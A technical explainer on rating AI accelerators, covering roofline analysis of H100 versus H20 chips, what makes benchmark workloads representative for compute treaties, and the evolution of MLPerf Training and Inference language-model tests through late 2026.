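# Keeping Reference Benchmark Workloads Representative for Rating AI Accelerators

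## What an AI chip is rated on, and why the choice of test matters

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to run AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying large tables of weights by tables of numbers that represent text. An accelerator does many thousands of these multiplications at once. Chip buyers and governments that regulate the chip trade want to know how much work one accelerator does compared with another. The answer depends on the task, because different AI tasks rely most heavily on different parts of the chip.

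Four properties limit an AI chip's performance. Peak performance is the theoretical maximum number of operations per second at a stated number format (the number of bits used to store each number). Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Memory capacity limits how large a model, and how much data about users' requests, the chip can hold. Chip-to-chip links determine how fast chips can exchange results when a job is too big for one chip.

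Readers can misjudge a chip's peak performance by a factor of two when reading a datasheet. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the SXM version of its H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. The dense figure is half as large, about 989 trillion. Peak performance also depends on the number format, since the same chip does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

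| Chip | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 3.35 | 80 |
| H200 SXM | about 990 | 4.8 | 141 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 96 |

The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die but different memory, according to IFP, an American think tank. A rating by peak performance would therefore give both chips the same score, although the H200 moves 43% more data per second. The H200 figures come from the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

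The H20 is a variant that Nvidia designed to comply with United States export rules, and its figures are less well sourced. A buyer posting as 12150073 in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, could not find an official datasheet and was advised to ask the sales team. The H20 numbers in the table come from a trade press article, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. They agree with those that Liu (2026) uses in *Think Before You Grid-Search* to analyze a working cluster of H20s.

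### Which work strains which part of the chip

Training is the process that sets a model's weights. The chips repeatedly run large batches of text through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Because the chips apply each weight to a lot of text at once, arithmetic speed often limits training. Training also uses many chips, up to 100,000 or more for the largest models according to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*. These chips must keep combining their results, so slow links leave them idle. Link speed differs a good deal between the chips of rival states. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's NVLink at over ten times the speed of the standard connection that Huawei's Ascend 910C uses, though Huawei has since developed a faster link.

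Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests, and it has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each weight the chip fetches from memory is used for every token in the prompt. So the longer the prompt, the more arithmetic the chip does per byte fetched. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the point where arithmetic becomes the limit at about 1,000 tokens. In its measurements with 4,000-token prompts, Nvidia's older A100 left about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle.

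Prefill also fills the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so the model doesn't have to compute them again. In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token the chip must fetch the weights and the whole cache, but it does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The user's wait for the first token, called time to first token (TTFT), depends mostly on prefill, and the time per output token after that (TPOT) depends on decode.

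Operators make decode more efficient by batching, which means processing many requests together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Batching doesn't save cache fetches in the same way, because each request has its own cache. A long context, meaning a long prompt or conversation, therefore strains both memory bandwidth and capacity. Liu considers a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion weights, running on sixteen H20s. The cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, or more than half a gigabyte for a request of 8,192 tokens. If the operator splits the model so that every chip holds a full copy of the cache, memory runs out at about 70 simultaneous requests. Splitting it so that each chip stores the cache only for its own requests raises the limit to about 644. These limits are calculated, not measured, but they differ ninefold on the same chips and model, so a test that specifies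 only the chips and the model leaves room for very different results.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is also a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but it saves much less memory traffic when requests run in batches, because different tokens use different experts. Liu calculates that if each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 64 requests uses about 87% of them. The chip then has to fetch most of the model from memory. The memory must also be large enough to hold all the experts. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the experts are on different chips, every MoE layer needs two rounds of traffic over the links between them, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results.

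A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. It generates nearly all of that text during decode, and the cache grows with every token, so reasoning shifts the load towards memory even when the prompt is short.

Model designers can also change which hardware resource is the bottleneck. DeepSeek's sparse attention lets the model read only selected parts of the cache at each step. According to Liu, this cuts cache reading time from 9.2 to 2.3 milliseconds per step, but the limit stays at about 70 requests because the whole cache must remain in memory in case a later step needs it.

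### The roofline model, worked for two chips

Engineers have a simple formula for all this, the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak performance) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

A plot of a chip's attainable performance against operations per byte slopes upward and then goes flat. The corner, called the ridge point, is peak performance divided by memory bandwidth. To the left of it, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed, and to the right, the chip runs at full arithmetic speed. For 16-bit numbers, the ridge point is 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte, for the H100 and 148 / 4.0, or 37, for the H20.

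Operations per byte are easy to estimate by counting only the weights. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the ratio equals the number of tokens the chip processes together. Decode for a single request has a ratio of about 1. Memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100 (4.0 / 3.35). Prefill of a 4,000-token prompt has a ratio of about 4,000, and the H100 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20 (989 / 148). The two chips are equally fast at 44 operations per byte. On this simple count, the H20 would be faster in a decode test with 16 simultaneous requests, and the H100 would be almost three times as fast in one with 128.

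Reading the cache lowers the ratio of operations to bytes, because batching does not raise the ratio for cache reads. For the DeepSeek-style model with 64 requests of 8,192 tokens, Liu calculates only about 11 operations per byte. That is well below the ridge points of both chips, so the H20 would keep its lead at that batch size. Liu also calculates that prefill of a single prompt of that length, at half of peak performance, would take at least 256 milliseconds on sixteen H20s and about 38 milliseconds on sixteen H100s.

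Published comparisons of the two chips are consistent with this account of decode. Before the H20 went into mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, put it over 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at peak and has 25% less delay between tokens when few requests run at once. The H20's higher bandwidth alone would shorten the delay by only 16%, so either something else helps, perhaps the larger memory, or the 25% figure is too high.

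Even with one model and one request at a time, the lengths of the prompt and answer can reverse the chips' ranking. Wei and colleagues tested their own serving system, on other chips, with four pairs of lengths that they considered typical of common uses. The table applies the roofline formula to those lengths for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, ignoring the cache. The times are theoretical minimums.

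| Use | Prompt / answer (tokens) | H100 | H20 | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 512 / 512 | 2.45 s | 2.10 s | H20, by 1.17 times |
| Balanced | 1,024 / 384 | 1.85 s | 1.65 s | H20, by 1.12 times |
| Questions on long documents | 2,048 / 256 | 1.26 s | 1.25 s | about equal |
| Summaries of articles | 4,096 / 64 | 0.37 s | 0.70 s | H100, by 1.9 times |

The H20 has the advantage when the prompt is less than about 8.4 times as long as the answer. A reasoning model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 10,000 is far below that threshold, because its prompt is only a tenth as long as its answer.

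The relative speed of other chips also depends on the phase. *Hetis* (2025) reports that the A100 is 7.9 times as fast as Nvidia's much older P100 in decode and 24.5 times as fast in prefill. The A100 is faster in both phases, but using the ratio from the wrong phase to convert a number of P100s into an equivalent number of A100s would give an answer off by a factor of about three.

The formula ignores the links between chips, which can decide the result when a model spans many chips. For one request at a time on sixteen H20s, Liu estimates that each token takes 0.6 milliseconds for fetching weights and 4.0 milliseconds for the delays of 122 exchanges between chips, so faster memory would barely change the result. In MoE models, operations per byte also no longer equal the batch size. Zhu and colleagues calculate that an A100 needs a batch of 156 tokens to keep its arithmetic units fully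 busy. In Mixtral 8x22B, where each token uses two of eight experts, a batch of that size sends an average of only 39 tokens to each expert, and the arithmetic units can reach no more than 25% of peak in that part of the model.

*SPAD* (2025) simulated H100s with more and less memory bandwidth, found that prefill time did not change in proportion, and proposed separate chips for prefill and decode. By 2026 chipmakers were selling such pairings. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists Amazon's chips paired with Cerebras's, Intel's with SambaNova's, and Nvidia's Rubin GPU with the Groq 3 LPU, which serves as a co-processor for decode. One Groq 3 moves about 150 terabytes per second but holds only half a gigabyte. No large language model fits on it, so a test that runs whole requests can rate only the system that includes the chip, not the chip by itself.

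### Peak and achieved performance

Datasheets list maximum rates, and chips come closer to some than to others. Memory bandwidth gets fairly close. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that an H200 reached 93–95% of its datasheet figure for plain reading and 87–90% for copying. Links between chips can fall much further short. The chips in Liu's H20 cluster exchanged results at an effective 43 gigabytes per second over connections with a nominal rate of 100.

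Arithmetic utilization varies the most. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled four models on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with slightly lower peak performance and more memory. The usual utilization counter averaged 92% for the main matrix multiplications in prefill and 9.4% in decode. For the expert layers of the one MoE model, it reached only 30–32% even in prefill.

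That counter can also overstate how much useful work the chip does. The H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and a batch of eight requests in decode fills only eight of them. With a batch of 32, one model showed about 72% utilization while half of every block was padding. A rating that multiplied peak performance by measured utilization would count that padding as useful work. Counting finished output, such as tokens per second at a stated quality, avoids the problem.

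Software accounts for another part of the gap. *Introducing Milabench* (Delaunay, Bouthillier and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of tests that Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, built to guide its own purchases. AMD's MI300X matched Nvidia's H100 in a low-precision test of multiplication alone, but fell behind it on every main benchmark. Delaunay and colleagues attributed this to Nvidia's more mature software and expected updates to change the results. They were rating chips for researchers who use common programs without modifying them, so the score should reflect the software. A regulator who wants to know what a determined state could get out of the same chip has less reason to lower its rating for weak software, since the owner can improve the software later.

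### What a representative test is

Instead of relying on a datasheet, one can test a chip on real tasks. A reference workload is a fixed task used to rate chips, and it specifies a model, a dataset, a quality target and a pattern of requests. The quality target is needed because a chip can gain speed by computing less accurately. In the first round of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, most tasks required 99% of the original model's accuracy (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*). The pattern of requests covers the lengths of prompts and answers, how many requests arrive together, and how long each may take.

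A reference suite is a set of reference workloads and a rule for combining their results. Milabench, for instance, uses a weighted geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the results with a weight for each test. The weights can matter as much as the tests. For a suite of two tests, long prefill and single-request decode, the roofline ratios above give the H100 a score about 2.4 times the H20's when the weights are equal. The H20 scores higher only if prefill has less than about 8.5% of the weight.

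A benchmark suite is representative if the speed ratios between chips on it match those on actual workloads. If one chip is twice as fast as another on the suite, it should be about twice as fast in use. A suite may therefore contain small or old models, provided that they strain the hardware in the same proportions as real use does. The definition also requires deciding whose use counts, and opinion is a poor guide to that. When Delaunay and colleagues asked Mila's professors to suggest tests, 60% of the suggestions concerned computer vision, but a review of 867 papers from the institute found vision in 37%.

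Representativeness is easy to confuse with other virtues of a test. Reproducibility means that someone else repeating the test gets the same result. Comparability over time means that scores from different years are on the same scale, which is simplest if the test never changes. Fairness between designs means that the test does not favour one kind of chip through an accident of how the test's models were developed.

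These aims can conflict, as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B shows. One step of that model works on tables 64 numbers wide, a common choice for models designed with GPUs in mind. Google's TPUs multiply in blocks of 256 by 256, so they fill the rest of each block with zeros and waste time on them. Google Cloud warns that the model could make TPUs look worse than they are and advises testing a chip on models whose dimensions suit it, such as Google's own Gemma 4. Google has an interest in this because it sells TPUs, but the mismatch is real. If many people run gpt-oss-120B, a suite that includes it is representative but, by Google's standard, unfair. Replacing it with Gemma 4 would make the comparison more favorable to TPUs but less like actual use, and new scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

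### Why a treaty would need a common rating

No treaty that limits computing power for AI is in force, though draft texts exist. Such an agreement between states with different chips would have to add up the capacity of unlike hardware. A simple count of chips would not work, because one chip may do several times the work of another. A natural unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses capacity in multiples of one H100, but its definition doesn't specify how to convert other chips. A thousand H20s come to about 150 H100-equivalents by peak performance and about 1,190 by memory bandwidth. Under a cap, a state that owned mainly H20s would prefer the lower figure, and its rival would prefer the higher. Separate caps on arithmetic and bandwidth would remove the need to convert between the two, but both would still rest on datasheet maximums, and chips differ widely in how close they come to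 those. A shared reference suite would rate every chip on the same work, but the parties would have to agree on what that work is.

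## MLPerf Training: the language-model test from BERT to DeepSeek-V3

Chipmakers, cloud companies and researchers started the MLPerf benchmarks in 2018 and have chosen the workloads together since then. MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, now runs the benchmarks. It publishes a round of results for its training suite, MLPerf Training, about every six months. It changed the language-model tests in each of the four rounds from June 2025 to November 2026.

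### What MLPerf Training measures

Each test measures the wall-clock time a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a quality target, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. In the closed division, all submitters (the organizations that enter results) must train the same model as the reference code, although they may rewrite the code for their own chips.

The measured time depends on two quantities:

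time to train = text needed to reach the target / text processed per second

A chip rating is meant to measure the second quantity, processing speed. The first, the amount of text the model needs, depends on training settings and luck, but the test can't leave it out because a number format with fewer bits can speed up processing but also make the model need more text. MLCommons (2026) reports that submitters in the June 2026 round used several recipes for training with 4-bit numbers, and that all had to reach the same accuracy.

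Submitters could also shorten the run by finding settings with which the model learns unusually fast. To prevent this, MLCommons compares each entry with the reference code under the same settings. If an entry reaches the target with less training than the reference code needed, MLCommons adjusts its time to reflect the expected amount of training. Times also vary by chance, because runs differ in the order of the text and in their random starting weights. Submitters therefore repeat each test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that these averages are accurate to about 5% for language tests, so a 3% lead could be due to chance.

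The target in most of the language tests is a "loss", the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token in text set aside for checking. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 37.

### From BERT to Llama 3.1 405B

The suite's earliest language tests were English–German translation tasks, which last appeared in the 2020 round. In that round, MLCommons added a test based on BERT, a model Google had published in 2018. The test trains BERT to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles until it reaches 72% accuracy. It stayed in the suite for five years, and MLCommons valued it because it ran on a single server and also scaled to hundreds of GPUs.

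Meanwhile, developers turned to much larger models that predict the next token. In 2022, MLCommons added a test based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and kept BERT alongside it. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold. Submitters had to split the model across chips, so the links between chips affected results far more than in the BERT test.

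GPT-3 had also become outdated by July 2024, when a proposal to replace it reached the consortium. According to MLCommons, it lacked design changes that newer models shared, such as grouped-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache by letting several parts of the model share entries. GPT-3 also had a context of only 2,048 tokens. The replacement, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has more than twice as many weights, and the test uses a context of 8,192 tokens. Llama was also a practical choice because people had downloaded models in the family more than 300 million times, Meta had published its training recipe, and all consortium members could get the weights. The new test appeared in version 5.0 of the suite in June 2025 and, according to MLCommons, immediately drew more entries than the GPT-3 test ever had.

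MLCommons justified choosing Llama 3.1 405B by its similarity in architecture and scale to leading models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was partly a guess, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the size or design of either model. Llama 3.1 405B is also a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In June 2026 Shriya Rishab, who co-chairs the group that maintains the suite, said that all major new generative models of the previous two years had used sparse designs, mostly mixture-of-experts (quoted by MLCommons). By that account, developers were already abandoning dense models when Llama was proposed, and the new test was out of date from its first round.

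### How a months-long training run becomes a short test

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is the first stage of training and can take months on thousands of chips. A benchmark has room for only a small slice of it. The slices used since GPT-3 start at different points:

| Test | First appearance | Weights (used per token) | Context (tokens) | Starting weights | Target loss |
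|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2022 | 175 billion (all) | 2,048 | partly trained for the test | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | v5.0, June 2025 | 405 billion (all) | 8,192 | Meta's finished model | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | v5.1, November 2025 | 8 billion (all) | 8,192 | random | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | v6.0, June 2026 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 4,096 | finished model plus 50 steps | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | v6.0, June 2026 | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | 8,192 | random | 3.34 |

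For GPT-3, a task force trained the model from random weights until its progress was steady, then saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Every submitter continued training from that checkpoint to the target.

MLCommons says this preparation used about 12.6 trillion tokens, which can't be right, because OpenAI trained the whole of GPT-3 on about 300 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so 12.6 trillion tokens would have taken 170 times as much compute as the checkpoint that the task force later made for Llama. The correct figure is probably 12.6 billion, about 4% of GPT-3's own training. MLCommons also writes that Llama 3.1 405B has four times as many training tokens as GPT-3, but four is the ratio of their context lengths. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, some fifty times as many as GPT-3.

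The task force tried the same method for Llama 3.1 405B and trained a checkpoint on 32 billion tokens, but runs that started from this checkpoint differed too much from one another. The task force concluded that the model was still in a very early phase of training. This is plausible, since 32 billion tokens is about 0.2% of what Meta used.

The task force then turned to Meta's finished model, whose progress was much steadier. But this model was already so well trained that it would learn nothing new from the test's dataset, a collection of English web text called C4, and so would have had no target to reach. The task force therefore changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each a number. It replaced Meta's tokenizer, which has about 128,000 tokens, with the 32,000-token one from the model Mixtral 8x22B. Llama's first layer has a row of weights for each token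 number, and the test loads only the first 32,000 rows. Because the numbers now stand for different pieces of text, the model has to adapt to them.

The target loss of 5.6 indicates how badly the swap disrupts the model. At that loss, the correct next token gets a typical probability of about 1 in 270, whereas the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which is trained from scratch, has to reach 1 in 27. The test is therefore an odd example of how a language model learns, but this matters little for rating chips. In a dense model, the chips do the same multiplications whatever the values of the weights, and the smaller vocabulary removes less than 1% of the weights.

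Cost influenced the remaining rules. Submitters run the test only three times, and their score is the median time. The task force fixed most training settings and supplied formulas for others, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), because submitters with the most chips could otherwise have used them to search for better settings. It also cut the text for checking the loss to 5,760 passages so that the checks would take little time compared with the training.

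Even so, an entry required at least 256 GPUs, according to MLCommons. That made a small test more important, but the small test was still BERT. In version 5.1, MLCommons replaced BERT with Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on one server. AMD led the new test's development. Training starts from random weights, so submitters don't need a checkpoint, and the model keeps its own tokenizer. The test drew 15% more entries than BERT had, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*.

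MLCommons considers the small model a good proxy for larger ones. This seems more plausible for arithmetic than for communication, because the small model's 16 gigabytes of weights fit on one chip, while the 405B model's weights need over 800 gigabytes and have to be spread over many chips.

### Mixture-of-experts models in version 6.0

Neither Llama test resembled the training of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In June 2026 MLCommons added two MoE tests, a large one based on DeepSeek-V3 and a small one based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, but uses about an eleventh as many for each token. Memory and the links between chips therefore matter more relative to arithmetic. NVIDIA describes the traffic between experts as bursty, with many chips sending tokens to a popular expert at the same moment.

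In an MoE model, the work depends on the values of the weights, because the model's router uses them to decide which experts each token goes to. Like the Llama test, the DeepSeek-V3 test starts from a finished model and uses a different tokenizer, in this case Llama's. This method had worked for Llama, but in DeepSeek-V3 the router sent far too many of the unfamiliar tokens to some experts and too few to others. MLCommons found that this imbalance lasted for about half of the test. The same early phase would take up very little of a real run, which lasts many weeks.

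Imbalance slows training because a layer isn't finished until its busiest chip has finished. If the experts on one chip receive twice the average number of tokens, the other chips wait. A test that ran in this state half the time would favour systems that handle imbalance well, even though imbalance mostly goes away as real training runs continue.

The task force addressed this with a warm start. It trained the model with the new tokenizer for 50 steps (weight updates) and gave all submitters the resulting checkpoint. Experts are now balanced for more than 98% of the test. MLCommons also forbids submitters from capping the number of tokens an expert accepts, so systems must have enough spare memory for the remaining peaks.

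The task force had to settle the batch size too, meaning the number of text sequences that the model processes in each step. The model ran efficiently with batches of 512 to about 2,000 sequences, but the rules demand at least 15,360. DeepSeek's own batches grew to that size during training, and the task force wanted to rule out record attempts with tiny batches that nobody would use in production. The learning rate follows from the batch size by a fixed formula:

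learning rate = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(batch size / 16,384)

The target loss is 3.6. The standard deviation between runs is 1.5% of the mean, much lower than in the small MoE test before its designers intervened.

MLCommons's description of the model contains a second odd figure, 160 "routed" experts (those the router chooses among). DeepSeek-V3 has 256 per layer, and Liu used the same number in calculations for its successor, V3.2. The older DeepSeek-V2 has 160. That figure also conflicts with MLCommons's statement that each layer's routed experts are spread evenly over 64 GPUs, since 256 experts would put four on each GPU but 160 would put two and a half. The reference code starts from DeepSeek's published weights, so the error is most likely in the description, not the benchmark.

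### Reducing chance in the GPT-OSS 20B test

GPT-OSS 20B is the MoE counterpart of Llama 3.1 8B and runs on a single server with eight GPUs. Training starts from random weights, so submitters avoid a large download, but the results are noisier. In early trials, the standard deviation between runs was about 15% of the mean. MLCommons gives a hypothetical example in which one run needs 170,000 text samples to reach the target and another needs 250,000, purely by chance.

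Suppose one chip is truly 10% faster than another, each runs the test once, and the variation follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 15%, the slower chip would win about one comparison in three. With 5%, it would win about one in thirteen. The task force, from AMD, Nvidia and NIT University, got the variation below 5% with three changes:

- It stopped reshuffling the text used for checking the loss. Every check now uses the same 1,024 samples. Routing is sensitive to the input, so different samples had caused spurious jumps in the loss.
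- It raised a constant called epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The training method, Adam, divides each weight's average recent gradient (the direction and strength of the correction it needs) by the gradient's typical size plus epsilon. When gradients are close to zero, a tiny epsilon lets the weight make a large jump. For a typical size of 10⁻⁷, the higher value makes the update about 90 times smaller.
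- It prescribed how widely the random starting weights are scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

Submitters also run the test ten times, which averages out much of the remaining variation. Many modern models use the lower epsilon, so the second change moves the test away from common practice. But like Llama's tokenizer swap, it doesn't change the amount of arithmetic per step, and it makes comparisons between chips much more reliable.

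GPT-OSS 20B's random start is harder to reconcile with the other MoE test, DeepSeek-V3. MLCommons removed the early period of imbalance from the DeepSeek-V3 test as unrepresentative, and described such a period as typical of MoE models. GPT-OSS 20B starts at the beginning of training, where one would expect the same imbalance. MLCommons presents it as a test of how well a system trains a sparse model "from its initial state". A chip's result on it may therefore be a weaker guide to performance in the long, balanced part of a real run.

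### Reinforcement learning in version 6.1

All of these tests cover pretraining. Developers follow it with post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pretraining on balance. One of his examples is Beam, a model that Reflection AI pretrained on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for less than four weeks. The company then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

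In November 2026, version 6.1 added the suite's first reinforcement-learning test for a language model. The test uses Qwen3.5 397B, an MoE model by Alibaba, and GRPO, a method that scores several attempts at the same task against one another. It came almost two years after DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which Lambert considers the start of the current era of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of load, because much of its computing goes into generating the attempts, mostly in decode. By the roofline ratios, the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100 in training limited by arithmetic, but is 1.19 times as fast in decode limited by memory bandwidth. If an H100 spent 80% of its time on such decode and 20% on updating the weights, the H20's total time would be 0.8 / 1.19 + 0.2 × 6.7, or about twice that of the H100. The 80% is only an illustration, and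 large batches would shift decode back towards being limited by arithmetic. Still, a suite with only pretraining tests would greatly underrate the H20 for such work.

Llama 3.1 405B is not among the seven tests that NVIDIA (2026) lists for version 6.1, so it lasted only three rounds. It overlapped with DeepSeek-V3 in version 6.0. If the same systems run both tests during an overlap, their results can be used to convert other systems' scores from one test to the other. The earlier tests did not overlap with their replacements. GPT-3 last appeared in version 4.1, one round before Llama 3.1 405B was introduced, and BERT was dropped in the round that introduced Llama 3.1 8B.

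### What the shortcuts cost

Short contexts are the easiest shortcut to quantify. Attention is the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, and its cost per token grows with the length of the text. For a dense model, the arithmetic for attention relative to the arithmetic for the weights is roughly

layers × context length × width / number of weights

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384. At the test's 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 4% to the computation. At 131,072 tokens, the longest context the finished model supports, it would add about 67%. The test therefore measures almost nothing about how well a chip handles attention over long texts. This is defensible for a pretraining test, because Meta and DeepSeek both did most of their pretraining at the lengths in the tests and extended the context later. The same reasoning does not apply to training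 agents on long tasks.

Every pretraining test since GPT-3 has used the C4 dataset, which saves submitters the work of preparing new data. C4 consists of English text from a 2019 web crawl. Its age and content barely affect the speed of dense models, since a chip processes a token of old web text as fast as a token of computer code. In MoE models, the text affects which experts process the tokens. Changing the tokenizer was enough to unbalance the load across experts in DeepSeek-V3, so a mixture of code, mathematics and many languages might also load the chips differently from C4. MLCommons has not published a comparison.

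The most striking shortcut is how short the runs are. NVIDIA reports that the fastest system in version 6.0 trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. It also reports a speed of 6,338 tokens per second for each GB300 on this model. At that speed, the 1,024 GB300s that took 8.03 minutes in version 6.1 would have processed about 3 billion tokens. That is about 50 steps at the smallest permitted batch size, and about 0.02% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train the model.

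A run with so few steps is enough to measure speed, but its quality target is a weak check on low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA found that using 8-bit numbers in the model's last layer did not harm the benchmark's stability, but small errors could still build up over the hundreds of thousands of steps in a full training run. A two-minute run will also rarely include a chip failure, whereas the large reinforcement-learning runs that Lambert describes use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks and must continue through many failures.

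Short runs on huge clusters also distort ratings per chip. Multiplying the time by the number of chips gives the chip-hours that each system needed for the same task:

| Test and round | Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, v5.1 | Blackwell | 5,120 | 10 | 853 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, v6.0 | GB200 | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| DeepSeek-V3, v6.0 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
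| DeepSeek-V3, v6.1 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V3, v6.1 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3, v6.1 | Vera Rubin | 256 | 16 | 68 |

The version 5.1 figures come from NVIDIA. The times for 1,024 chips are in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026), and the time for 256 chips is in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026).

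On DeepSeek-V3, eight times as many GB300s trained only four times as fast. Each chip therefore appears half as capable in the large cluster as in the smaller one, which is as large a difference as that between the GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin. Better software in the later round may explain some of the difference between the clusters, but the batch size also limits large clusters. With 15,360 sequences per step, 8,192 GPUs average fewer than two each, which leaves little work to overlap with communication. Vera Rubin lost only about 3% of its efficiency from 256 to 1,024 chips. A per-chip rating would have to fix the cluster size as well as the model.

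The model matters as well. NVIDIA compared Vera Rubin with the GB300 on all seven tests of version 6.1, using equal numbers of chips:

| Test | Chips of each kind | Vera Rubin's speed relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4 |
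| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 1.56. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B is more likely due to the size of the model or cluster than to the new chip being especially good at MoE models, since GPT-OSS 20B is also an MoE model and has the same ratio as Llama. A regulator would count Vera Rubin as 2 GB300s if they rated it on DeepSeek-V3, but as 1.4 if they used the reinforcement-learning test.

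Comparisons between rival makers are scarcer. *Technical Dive into AMD’s MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) lists AMD's entries for version 6.0, which include neither of the MoE tests. AMD added GPT-OSS 20B in version 6.1. The five tests in AMD's *Posts by Sathish Sanjeevi* still don't include DeepSeek-V3 or reinforcement learning, the two closest to how developers train their largest models, so AMD's own entries can't be used to compare its chips with Nvidia's on those two tests.

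## MLPerf Inference: from chatbot answers to reasoning models

MLCommons also runs a suite for trained models, MLPerf Inference, and publishes a round of results about every six months. One time per test is enough for training, because no user is waiting for a response during the run. In inference, a chip that serves thousands of users well when they can tolerate delays may serve a few users badly when they need fast responses, so the suite times the same model under several conditions. The suite has also changed quickly. Each of the six rounds from March 2024 to September 2026 added a new language test, and two of them also tightened the time limits of an existing one.

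### How an inference test runs

A standard program, the load generator, sends requests to the system in a set pattern and measures the response, as MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes. Each pattern is a "scenario", and data-centre tests of language models mainly use three:

- Offline: the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in batches of any size. The result is the number of tokens per second.
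- Server: requests arrive at random moments, as they would from many independent users. The result is the highest throughput at which the system still keeps within limits on the time to first token (TTFT) and the time per output token (TPOT).
- Interactive: the same as the server scenario, but with tighter limits.

The limits apply at the 99th percentile, so 99 requests in 100 must meet them. A good average is not enough.

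Every test also has an accuracy floor. For Llama 3.1 405B, an entry in the closed division must reach 99% of the score the model gets with 16-bit numbers, according to MLCommons. The score for summaries depends on how much their wording overlaps with reference summaries, and questions with a definite answer need an exact match.

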